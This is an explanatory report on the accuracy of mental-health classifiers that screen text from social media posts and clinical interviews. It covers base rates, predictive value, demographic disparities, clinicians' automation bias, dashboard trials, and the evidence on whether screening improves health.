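Suppose a programme screens N people and the base rate is π, so that N × π of them are ill and N × (1 − π) are well. The classifier flags N × π × sensitivity ill people and N × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) well people. Dividing the ill people flagged by everyone flagged cancels out N and gives

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) ÷ (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

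About 5.7% of adults aged 20 and over have a depressive disorder at any given time, according to the World Health Organization's *World mental health today* (2025). Among 10,000 such adults, 570 would have one and 9,430 would not.

Utsa's classifier of Reddit posts had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.94 on a test set with nearly equal numbers of anxiety and control posts. It sorted single posts by the forum they came from, so applying these rates to depressed adults optimistically assumes that they would hold for a different condition, label and setting. A less optimistic estimate comes from Kelley and colleagues, who tested a Twitter classifier against a depression questionnaire and found a sensitivity of 0.52 and a specificity of 0.63.

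| Among 10,000 adults | With the Reddit error rates | With the questionnaire error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged (of 570) | 490 | 296 |
| Ill people missed | 80 | 274 |
| Well people flagged (of 9,430) | 581 | 3,489 |
| Positive predictive value | 46% | 8% |

In the Reddit test, 93% of flagged posts came from anxiety forums, but in the screening programme fewer than half of the flagged people would be ill, and F1 would drop from 0.89 to 0.60. Utsa cites the 93% as a reason the approach suits large-scale screening and lists it among the figures a programme should disclose. A flagged person who read that figure would think they were twice as likely to be ill as they really were.

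With the questionnaire error rates, the programme would flag 38% of everybody. A flagged person would have an 8% chance of being depressed and an unflagged person a 4% chance, so the result would hardly matter to either of them. A stricter threshold is little help. Another version of the classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.33 and a specificity of 0.79, would flag 188 ill people and 1,980 well ones, which is 9%. (These are rough figures, because the error rates come from a questionnaire and the base rate refers to disorders.)

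The same calculation is easier in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds of illness after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The last part, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), is the likelihood ratio. It is about 14 for the Reddit error rates and 1.4 for the questionnaire error rates. At a base rate of 5.7%, well people outnumber ill people by 16.5 to 1, so a flagged person is more likely to be ill than well only if the classifier's likelihood ratio is above 16.5. The table applies the two ratios to other base rates.

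| Population | Base rate | Predictive value, ratio of 14 | Predictive value, ratio of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults worldwide, schizophrenia | 0.4% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Adults worldwide, depression | 5.7% | 46% | 8% |
| American primary care patients, PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 23% | 81% | 30% |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 93% | 58% |

The primary care figure comes from the recordings that Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues analysed. At that base rate, a clinic could get some value from the better classifier, even though it would be a poor choice for screening the public.

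Schizophrenia is so rare that screening the general population for it looks hopeless at anything near current accuracy. At the error rates of the classifier that Ernala and colleagues trained on patients, screening 10,000 adults would find 28 of the 40 who have schizophrenia and falsely flag about 1,100 others. That false alarm rate was measured on only nine volunteers, but even a rate of 1% would mean falsely flagging about 100 people to find the same 28.

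### 48,000 random Twitter users

In *Mental Health Surveillance over Social Media with Digital Cohorts*, Amir, Dredze and Ayers (2019) applied classifiers of this kind to something close to a general population. They trained a depression classifier on 327 users from the CLPsych 2015 data who had stated a diagnosis, plus an equal number of controls, and a PTSD classifier on 246 users and their controls. They then ran both on about 48,000 American Twitter users chosen at random rather than for anything they had written about their health.

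The classifiers flagged 30.2% of these users for depression and 30.8% for PTSD, while the official US estimates cited in the paper are 6.7% and 3.6%. Amir and colleagues caution that the figures are not directly comparable, because the official estimates are older and the one for depression counts only major depressive episodes, while the classifier may also flag milder depression. They also had not adjusted their sample to match the US population.

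These caveats could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. If 6.7% of the users were depressed and the classifier flagged all of them, only 22% of the flagged users would be depressed. Even if the true rate were double the official one, that share would be at most 44%. An ordinary classifier could produce this result. With a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.73, which would look respectable on balanced data, it would flag 30% of a population in which 6.7% are depressed, and about one in six of those flagged would be depressed.

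### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Many classifiers also give each person a probability, and a clinician might read a score of 0.90 as a 90% chance of illness. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, point out that these probabilities are not valid if the share of ill people in the training data differs from the share in the real world, as it often does in studies that compare cases with controls. If half of the people in the training data were ill, the classifier in effect starts from a 50% chance for everybody and adjusts it according to the text.

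A standard formula replaces the old starting point with the right one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives it from Bayes' theorem for any number of classes. With two classes, it is

corrected p = (a × p) ÷ (a × p + b × (1 − p))

where a is the new base rate divided by the old one, and b is the new share of well people divided by the old share.

Suppose a classifier trained on data in which half the people were ill gives a score of 0.90 in a clinic where 10% of people are ill. Then a = 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2 and b = 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8, so the corrected probability is (0.2 × 0.90) ÷ (0.2 × 0.90 + 1.8 × 0.10) = 0.50. It is quicker to use odds. The score is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, and the odds of illness in the clinic before reading the text are 1 to 9. Multiplying them gives 1 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.50. At the WHO base rate of 5.7%, the corrected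 probability would be 0.35.

This step is necessary even when a classifier is well calibrated on the original data, meaning that, for example, 90% of the cases it scores at 0.90 are ill. Utsa reports an average calibration error of about three percentage points and concludes that the probabilities are suitable for sorting people by risk. That conclusion holds for a population in which half of the posts come from anxiety forums. A programme that used the uncorrected scores on the public would wrongly put many people in the top risk group.

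The correction also changes the natural threshold. With balanced training data, a corrected probability is above 0.5 only when the original score is above 1 minus the new base rate, or 0.943 in the WHO example. The correction doesn't change the classifier's ranking of people or its AUC, so it can't make a weak classifier more informative, only stop people from reading too much into the scores.

The formula allows the shares of ill and well people to change but assumes that the features within each group stay the same, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. For a mental health classifier, this means that ill people in the clinic must write or talk as ill people did in the training data, and well people as the controls did. Statisticians call this kind of change prior probability shift, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists "target shift" and "label shift" among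 its other names. The derivation in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* mistakenly reverses the assumption and treats the chance of illness given the text as fixed, which would leave nothing to correct.

Most of the evidence on patients and interviews suggests that classifiers trained on social media posts don't work on them. Suppose that on Reddit, ill people were nine times as likely as well people to produce text that scores 0.90, but that in a clinic, where everybody describes their problems, they are only 1.5 times as likely. At a base rate of 10%, a patient with that score has a 14% chance of being ill. A formula that adjusts the score only for the base rate would give 50%, because it assumes the ratio from Reddit still holds.

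Smaller errors also remain after the correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which uses the same correction to evaluate clinical classifiers, shows that it does not change the size of a score's error on the log-odds scale. If the classifier gave 0.90 where the right answer on the original data was 0.80, its odds were 2.25 times too high, and they are still 2.25 times too high after the correction. At a base rate of 10%, it would give 0.50 where the right answer is 0.31. A clinic can find such errors only by comparing the scores with diagnoses for a sample of its own patients.

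### When the people who aren't depressed have something else

Specificity is an average over everybody who doesn't have the condition, so it depends on who those people are. In most social media datasets they are random users, few of whom were in distress when they posted. A psychiatric clinic has to distinguish depressed patients from people who may have an anxiety disorder or early psychosis, or who may be grieving. These people also sleep badly and feel hopeless, and they come to the clinic to talk about it. Specificity measured on random users can therefore be too high for a clinic. Epidemiologists call this error spectrum bias, and correcting for the base rate doesn't remove it.

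Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people, 400 of them with depression, and uses a classifier with the Reddit error rates. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly flags 6% of people with no mental health problem, as it did with control posts, but 60% of people with a different problem.

| Patients | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 400 | 344 |
| Anxiety, grief or psychosis, without depression | 400 | 240 |
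| None of these | 200 | 12 |

If specificity were 0.94, as published, 91% of the flagged patients would be depressed. The actual share is 58%, because specificity in this clinic is only 0.58. The high base rate makes a positive result more likely to be correct, but depressed and non-depressed patients in this clinic are much harder to tell apart, which leads to more false positives.

Nobody has measured that 60%, but several findings suggest that a high figure is realistic. Kelley and colleagues' depression model was not specific to depression, and neither were its individual features. The team checked the ten LIWC features most closely associated with depression scores against the other questionnaires. All ten were also associated with generalised anxiety and schizotypy, and eight with social anxiety. To separate the conditions, a classifier would need features associated with them in opposite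 directions, but none of the ten had a significant association in the opposite direction with any of the other questionnaires. For almost every kind of symptom, people with more symptoms also tweeted and replied more.

Language markers linked to depression may not be specific to it. According to *What Are the Characteristics of User Texts and Behaviors in Chinese Depression Posts?*, Lyons and colleagues compared forums and found more first-person singular pronouns among users with generalised anxiety, borderline personality disorder, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and schizophrenia, though some of this may come from the forums themselves. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, a study of how people recount bad memories, does not establish whether its markers reflect depression or a general tendency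 towards negative emotion.

Among the random Twitter users, the two classifiers flagged 20% for both depression and PTSD, or two thirds of those flagged for depression. Amir and colleagues don't find this surprising, since about half of people with PTSD also have major depression. But PTSD is the rarer condition, so most people with depression should not have it. Even if everyone with PTSD were also depressed, only about half of depressed people would have PTSD (3.6 ÷ 6.7), if the official estimates are roughly right. The classifiers were probably responding to something the two groups of disclosing users had in common.

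Sensitivity also depends on how severely ill the patients are. Users who announce a diagnosis or join a support forum may be more severely affected than the average person with depression. A classifier's sensitivity could therefore fall in a screening programme, which would see many mild cases, while the patient mix in a clinic lowered its specificity. In a programme for severely ill patients, its sensitivity might rise. Papers that report error rates seldom describe the ill group in enough detail to predict whether sensitivity would rise or fall.

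### Men and women, Black and White users

Even if a classifier had the same error rates in every group, a positive result would be more likely to be correct in groups where depression is more common. WHO estimates that 6.9% of adult women and 4.6% of adult men have a depressive disorder. With the Reddit error rates, a flagged woman would have a 51% chance of being depressed and a flagged man a 40% chance. Race is harder to allow for because survey results conflict. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) compares two American surveys. One found no significant difference in depression between racial groups, and the other found it to be 1.25 times as common among White people.

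The error rates themselves also seem to differ. Aguirre and colleagues trained depression classifiers on Twitter users who had stated a diagnosis and an equal number of controls. They used two datasets, CLPsych, with 950 people, and Multitask, with 2,800. Nobody had recorded the users' race, so the team used software to infer race and gender from their tweets and kept only the confident guesses. They combined Black, Asian and Hispanic users into one group because there were so few of them.

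On CLPsych, F1 was 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of colour. On Multitask, men of colour had the low score. The table also shows the results when the team trained on equal numbers from each group.

| Group in Multitask | F1, all training data | F1, equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.48 |

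Balancing the groups roughly halved the gap between White men and men of colour, but almost entirely by making the classifier worse for White men, because it meant discarding most of the data. When the team instead matched the groups to survey estimates of who is depressed, F1 for men of colour rose to about 0.55, and performance for the other groups fell less than it had with balancing.

The individual scores are hard to interpret. Women of colour had the worst result in one dataset and the best in the other, and men of colour had a respectable 0.76 on CLPsych, which suggests that the scores depended on a handful of people. Controls were also matched by age and gender but not by race, so a low F1 could partly mean that few of the men of colour had stated a diagnosis. The study is decent evidence that performance is unstable for people of colour, but weaker evidence of how large the disadvantage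 is.

Aguirre and Dredze (2021), in *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, looked for the causes by sorting the same users' tweets into topics. Among men of colour in Multitask, the topics that most distinguished depressed users from controls included the boy bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer. Those topics did not include mental health, which did distinguish depressed users in the other groups. The band topics were also associated with classification errors. Among men of colour, 95% of the One Direction talk came from users the classifier got wrong, compared with 2% among women of colour.

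Dialect may mislead the classifiers too. Among women of colour in CLPsych, misclassified users accounted for 58% of a topic made up of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25% among White women. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the classifier became oversensitive to the dialect because the training data contained so few examples of it. This might explain why Amir and colleagues' classifiers flagged Black and Hispanic users more often than White users, even though official figures show that mental illness is more common among White Americans. Amir and colleagues raise that possibility, but they also note that Black and Hispanic Americans with a mental illness are less likely to get treatment, so official figures may miss some of them. Without clinical labels for those users, nobody can tell which of them were false alarms and which had an undiagnosed illness.

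### A test with equal numbers and a questionnaire

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of these problems. Its 868 American participants reported their own race, completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts. Half were Black and half were White, and the two groups were similar in age and in their balance of men and women. The team trained one model on each group and tested both models on held-out people from each group. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

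| Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The White-trained model explained about 15% of the variation in White users' scores and less than 2% in Black users'. With 434 people in each half, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance. More surprisingly, the second row shows that training on Black users' posts did not help, and the resulting model worked better on White users than on Black users. So collecting more balanced data would probably not be enough, at least with these features. Models built on BERT showed the same pattern.

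The pronoun "I", the marker with the most support across settings, was associated with depression only in the White participants. Black participants used it more often overall, whether or not they were depressed. A classifier that counts frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression would therefore tend to give Black users higher scores, and more of its positive results for them would be false. Aguirre and colleagues had similarly found in their Twitter data that first-person pronouns did not distinguish depressed people of colour from controls in CLPsych, or depressed men of colour from controls in Multitask.

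Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black Americans, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that the result may instead reflect how people use Facebook, because posts there are public and people who face prejudice have extra reason to keep signs of mental illness for private conversations. He adds that newer language models were trained on far more text by Black writers than BERT was, and that Black Americans differ greatly from one another.

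These are fair objections to the idea that Black people's language contains no signs of depression. They do little to defend a classifier trained on public posts, since De Freitas mainly argues that the signs are missing from public posts. His suggestion that current models would do better is plausible, because they did much better than word counts on recordings of primary care visits. However, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested it on a sample like this one.

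### People with few posts or none

The racial imbalance in the datasets probably comes more from how cases were found than from who uses Twitter, because the method depends on who feels able to announce a diagnosis. Aguirre and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of American Twitter users were White, compared with 64% of the population, and men and women used the site about equally. But White people and women were over-represented in both depression datasets, even after allowing for higher rates of depression among women, and the training portion of CLPsych contained no Hispanic men.

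Age is different because the platform's users are themselves skewed. Amir and colleagues' random sample had too many young adults and far too few teenagers. Kelley and colleagues' participants were 30 years old on average, two thirds were women, and the older participants had fewer symptoms of depression. Worldwide, however, WHO estimates that depression is most common at ages 60 to 64, at 6.5%, compared with 5.0% at ages 25 to 29. An American survey found lower rates in old age, so the pattern may vary by country. A model trained on a sample like Kelley and colleagues' could learn to treat sounding young as a sign of depression, and would then underestimate the risk for patients in their sixties.

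Error rates leave out people who don't post at all. About 72% of American adults used at least one social media platform, according to a survey that Kelley and colleagues cite. If depressed adults were as likely as others to use one, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.86 among users could find at most 62% of the depressed adults in the population, even if every user had written enough to analyse and agreed to share it.

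## What clinician judgement can and cannot correct

A classifier that makes many mistakes could still be useful if clinicians caught them. Clinicians can step in when researchers choose the training labels, when the trained classifier flags someone, or when clinician and patient decide what to do after an assessment. How much clinicians can correct depends largely on the information they can see.

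### Checking the training labels

The two psychiatrists who read Twitter users' statements for Ernala and colleagues rated each claim of a schizophrenia diagnosis as genuine, noisy or "maybe". Their agreement between genuine and noisy, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81. Kappa shows how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

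A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure is high for a psychiatric judgement, although it apparently leaves out the accounts that either psychiatrist rated "maybe", which were presumably the hardest to judge.

The psychiatrists relied on cues such as mentions of medication, symptoms and stable or unstable mood. In cross-validation, the positive predictive value was 0.81 with the labels they had checked and 0.72 with the unchecked ones, though perhaps a third of that gain came from the larger share of cases in the checked dataset. On patients, the classifier trained on the checked labels did no better than guessing.

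The psychiatrists could remove jokes and doubtful claims from a group of people who had announced a diagnosis, but they couldn't add patients who had never announced one. Their checks may also have made the group less typical, because someone who often writes about medication and symptoms is easier to accept as genuine than someone who mentions a diagnosis once and then posts about other things.

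### Agreement about what a post says

Other researchers ask experts to check a classifier's output. Saha, Torous and colleagues (2020), in *Psychosocial Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used classifiers trained on Reddit forums such as r/depression and r/anxiety to label about 100 million tweets. As evidence of "clinical validity", they cite earlier work in which the classifiers agreed on 87% of Twitter posts with experts who had judged the posts by DSM-5 symptoms. In another study they cite, human coders and the classifiers agreed with a kappa of 0.83.

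Raw percentage agreement can overstate how well a classifier performs. If four in five posts contained no symptoms, two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, and 87% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.59.

Even perfect agreement between experts and a classifier would be weak evidence of who is ill, because both judge the same text and the experts have not met the writers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are depressed. Over a month, 30 of the depressed people and 60 of the others post something that sounds like a symptom of depression. The experts and the classifier both flag all of these posts and no others, so kappa is 1. But they identify only 30 of the 100 depressed people, a sensitivity of 0.30, and only 30 of the 90 people they flag are depressed, a positive predictive value of 0.33.

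Example posts from Saha and colleagues show how this can happen. One person wrote of being "so sick and tired of the #coronavirus", and the classifiers labelled the post as anxiety and stress. Another person, in the study with the human coders, asked for resources for talking to someone about depression, and may have been worried about a friend.

Saha and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people expressed more distress in spring 2020 than a year earlier, and found an increase of about 14%. Agreement about posts is a reasonable check for that purpose, but it is misleading to cite the 87% agreement as evidence that the classifiers can identify people who are ill.

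Some newer systems simulate the clinician. *Predicting Depression in Screening Interviews from Interactive Multi-Theme Collaboration* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for DAIC-WOZ interviews that adjusts the importance of themes such as family and work, using feedback from a language model instead of a clinician. Accuracy was 0.94 with this step and 0.81 without it, but the gain isn't evidence of what clinical judgement adds.

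### Reviewing the people a classifier flags

A clinician who assesses a flagged person can ask questions that a reader of tweets can't, and should be able to clear most false alarms, but this takes time. The number of assessments needed to find each ill person is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. In the imagined programme for 10,000 adults, clinicians would need about 13 assessments to find each depressed person at the error rates from Kelley and colleagues' questionnaire test, compared with about 18 if they chose people at random. Assessing everyone flagged at those error rates, at an hour each, would take nearly 3,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for two clinicians. At the optimistic Reddit error rates, clinicians would need only about two assessments per depressed person.

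The clinician can do nothing for ill people whom the classifier doesn't flag. If the classifier and the clinician make errors independently, then

programme sensitivity = classifier's sensitivity × clinician's sensitivity

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.52 and the clinician reviewing its positives recognises 90% of the depressed people they assess, the programme finds 47% of depressed people, slightly fewer than the classifier flagged. If the clinician wrongly diagnoses only 5% of the well people they see, specificity rises from 0.63 to 0.98, which makes a positive result far more trustworthy.

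A programme could at least estimate how many depressed people it misses by assessing a random sample of people it hadn't flagged. In this example, about 4% of unflagged people would be depressed, so a sample of 100 would usually include a few. The programme still wouldn't find the depressed people outside the sample.

### Deferring to the software

These calculations assume that reviewers reach their own judgements, but reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people both act on wrong advice from automated systems and overlook problems the systems fail to flag, though the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns of the same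 two errors in psychological practice, but supports the point with an experiment on physicians.

The closest experiment to a test of a mental health classifier concerns autism. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads a child's clinical notes, underlines sentences that match DSM-5 criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians judged four real cases, two with the software and two without. They were right 57% of the time with it and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

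The table shows the decisions made with the software. Leroy and colleagues report percentages, and these are the only counts that fit them.

| | Correct when the software was right | Correct when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians still in training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Fully trained clinicians | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The trainees never successfully overruled a wrong suggestion, but they had only four chances. The wrong suggestions came from only two cases, which may have been harder for everybody. Clinicians were highly confident both when the software was right and when it was wrong, which is more worrying for a programme that relies on reviewers.

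*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 80% with correct suggestions to 20% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of such experiments, found that wrong advice often made diagnoses less accurate, but that users followed it less often than correct advice and experts were harder to mislead.

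Wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of 259 clinicians outside mental health. Hiding doubtful predictions reduces this harm, but clinicians in the study undertreated patients more often when the system withheld its prediction. A family doctor might similarly be reassured when a classifier doesn't flag depression, and not ask about mood. Some of the people the classifier missed would then be less likely to be identified.

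The radiologists saw mostly correct suggestions. When nine out of ten flags from a screening classifier are false alarms, a busy reviewer might instead stop taking any of them seriously.

### Clinicians shown their patients' social media

A clinician could also use a classifier as one more source of information about patients already in treatment. In *Clinician Perspectives on Using Computational Mental Health Insights From Patients’ Social Media*, Yoo, Ernala and colleagues (2021) built a prototype from the Facebook data of consenting patients with mood disorders and showed it to 15 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers.

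The prototype placed a graph beside questions from standard interviews. The graph beside "How have you been sleeping in the past several days?", for example, showed the clinician how many times the patient had posted between midnight and 5 a.m. The graph beside the question about mood showed how many posts a word-based classifier had labelled as depressed. The data came from the eight most active of 110 patients, so most patients' graphs would be emptier.

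The clinicians thought the software could help when a patient forgot when a symptom began, or claimed to sleep well while posting all night. A psychiatrist could also use it to look for changes after adjusting a dose. They mostly wanted to raise such discrepancies gently and ask the patient to explain them. This is much safer than using the software for diagnosis, because the patient can correct it.

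They also doubted the data. One asked whether a post about listening to sad songs would count as low mood, and another pointed out that a patient might be taking a break from Facebook. If a patient said they were fine but the software reported suicidal posts, one psychiatrist would ask about the posts but trust the patient's account more. Several wanted to read any post flagged as depressed or suicidal, but the prototype hid the text to protect privacy. Hiding the text makes the classifier's mistakes harder to correct, because a clinician can't check whether a flagged post expresses distress or just quotes a song lyric.

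The clinicians also worried that they could be held responsible if they had access to a patient's data and missed a Saturday night post about suicide. Yoo and colleagues meant the tool for use only during appointments, but the clinicians feared that patients who shared their data would expect somebody to be watching at all hours. The clinicians also expected the tool to add work in busy clinics.

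### Consent and what patients expect

Requiring consent may exclude the patients for whom the data would be most useful. One psychologist in the study would have wanted the prototype mainly for patients she didn't trust to be open with her, but she expected them to refuse. Patients who agreed would probably answer her questions honestly anyway. Patients may also censor their posts once they know a clinician can see them, which would change the language the classifier analyses.

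Monitoring social media could harm some patients. *Testing a Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity* cites a study in which therapists monitored the social media of adolescents at risk of suicide. Some of the adolescents said this might make them less likely to seek support from peers online. The paper also cites evidence that adults are less willing to share private communications than data such as whether their phone screen is on. People may not want a psychiatrist to read even their public posts.

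Patients may not accept it when a clinician overrules the software. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, a survey of 500 people, 53% said they would question their mental health professional's assessment if an AI program with 80% accuracy disagreed. If 80% accuracy meant a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 each, then in the general population only about one in five people the program flagged for depression would have it. A clinician who disagreed with a flag would usually be right, but might still have to persuade the patient.

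### A trial in psychiatric clinics

In *Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity in the Clinical Care*, Miller, Lhaksampa and colleagues (2025) tested whether such information helps patients. They randomly assigned 97 patients with mood or anxiety disorders to usual care or to care in which the clinician also had a dashboard of the patient's messages and social media activity. The dashboard showed how often and when the patient wrote, the main themes, and trends in pronoun use. It also contained excerpts, which stayed hidden until the patient gave permission during an appointment.

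Over three months, the average PHQ-9 score was 8.7 with the dashboard and 9.6 without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points better to 1.5 points worse. Clinicians with the dashboard discussed patients' digital activity at about one appointment per patient, against 0.2 in usual care, but they didn't adjust treatment more often. An earlier trial by Merchant and colleagues in 2023, which Miller and colleagues cite, also found no improvement from showing therapists patients' digital data.

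The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and many patients had fairly mild symptoms at the start. Miller and colleagues also couldn't tell how often clinicians opened the dashboard. However, clinicians with the dashboard didn't change treatment more often than those providing usual care, which suggests that what they learned from it seldom altered their decisions. Recruiting about 100 patients took more than three years, partly because of the pandemic and doubts about privacy. Those who joined rated their relationship with their clinician about as highly as patients in usual care.

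### Whether screening improves health

Identifying a depressed person helps only if it leads to something useful, and official bodies disagree about whether that happens often enough to justify screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommends screening all adults for depression but considers the evidence on screening for suicide risk insufficient, according to *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026). An earlier version of its advice, in *Summary of Recommendations and Evidence*, was to screen where staff were available to support depression care and not to screen routinely elsewhere. Its statement *Screening for Depression in Adults* (2016) also called for adequate systems for diagnosis, treatment and follow-up.

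Britain's standing advice is not to screen adults for depression. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026) gives the reasons from its 2020 review. The test would wrongly identify many people, and it was uncertain whether screening would reduce the harm from depression or whether treating mild cases would prevent severe ones. In May 2026 the committee began consulting on a proposal to stop reviewing the topic until important new evidence appears.

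That proposal is based on the UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for depression in adults* (2026), which looked for studies published since August 2019 and found three on whether screening improves health. In the most informative of the three, American researchers randomly assigned 1,500 heart patients with no history of depression to three groups and followed them for 18 months.

| Group | Change in quality-adjusted life years | Days without depression |
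|---|---|---|
| Screened, clinician told, treatment provided if positive | −0.06 | 343 |
| Screened, clinician told | −0.06 | 351 |
| Not screened | −0.06 | 339 |

Screening made no detectable difference, even with treatment provided. Treatment may still have helped the patients who received it, since only those who screened positive could. If a tenth of a group were treated and each gained 60 days without depression, the group's average would rise by only six days, well within the trial's margin of error of about 22 days. But a programme has to justify the cost of screening everybody, so the average benefit across the whole group still matters. A trial in stroke patients also found little or no benefit.

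The third study compared almost five million Taiwanese adults who had a check-up that included depression screening with an equal number who didn't. The screened group was 63% more likely to start treatment for depression and 7% less likely to enter a psychiatric hospital, but no less likely to die by suicide. People who attend check-ups may differ from those who don't in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, so the small difference in admissions is weak evidence of a benefit.

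Screening without a clinician looks even less promising. *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening* reports that 4,878 people completed the PHQ-9 online in DISCOVER, a German trial. Of these, 1,178 scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis or treatment, and researchers randomly assigned them to receive automated feedback or none. The feedback told people that they had significant symptoms, advised them to seek a diagnosis and provided links to services. *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?* reports that the feedback neither reduced the severity of depression nor led to sufficient care.

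Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, checked the same trial for harm. They found no increase in misdiagnosis or unnecessary treatment, but after a month suicidal thoughts had worsened in 12.3% of people who received standard feedback, compared with 6.4% of those who received none. The increase was smaller and not statistically significant with feedback tailored to the person, and neither kind had a clear effect at six months. They tested several outcomes, so the result may be chance, but it is a reason not to send automated warnings to people whom nobody will contact.

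DISCOVER is a discouraging precedent for text classifiers because the PHQ-9 is a better test than most of them. Sikorski and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of both 0.85 for the PHQ-9 against diagnostic interviews, but the UK committee puts the positive predictive value of depression questionnaires in the general population at only 10–32%. A classifier could reach people who would never fill in a questionnaire, but those people would still need to get effective treatment.

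None of these trials used a text classifier to choose whom to assess. The two dashboard trials come closest, but their patients were already in care, so these two trials can't show whether screening untreated people by what they write would improve their health.

### The position of the US regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by November 2025, but none for mental health, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). It had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices of any kind. (Leroy and colleagues mention an AI device for diagnosing autism with enough evidence for regulatory approval. The FDA's document defines mental illness to include autism, so the agency may have classified that device differently.)

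Whether a classifier counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. US law covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so software sold to clinics for diagnosing depression would normally qualify, while software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to a disease, does not. Most mental health apps are consumer wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed, and the agency acknowledges that users may not know the difference.

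The FDA wrote the document, which does not set policy, for a meeting of outside advisers. The agency asked them how the benefits and risks of such a device differ depending on whether a health professional oversees it or it works alone. It also warned that a professional may not understand how to monitor the technology.
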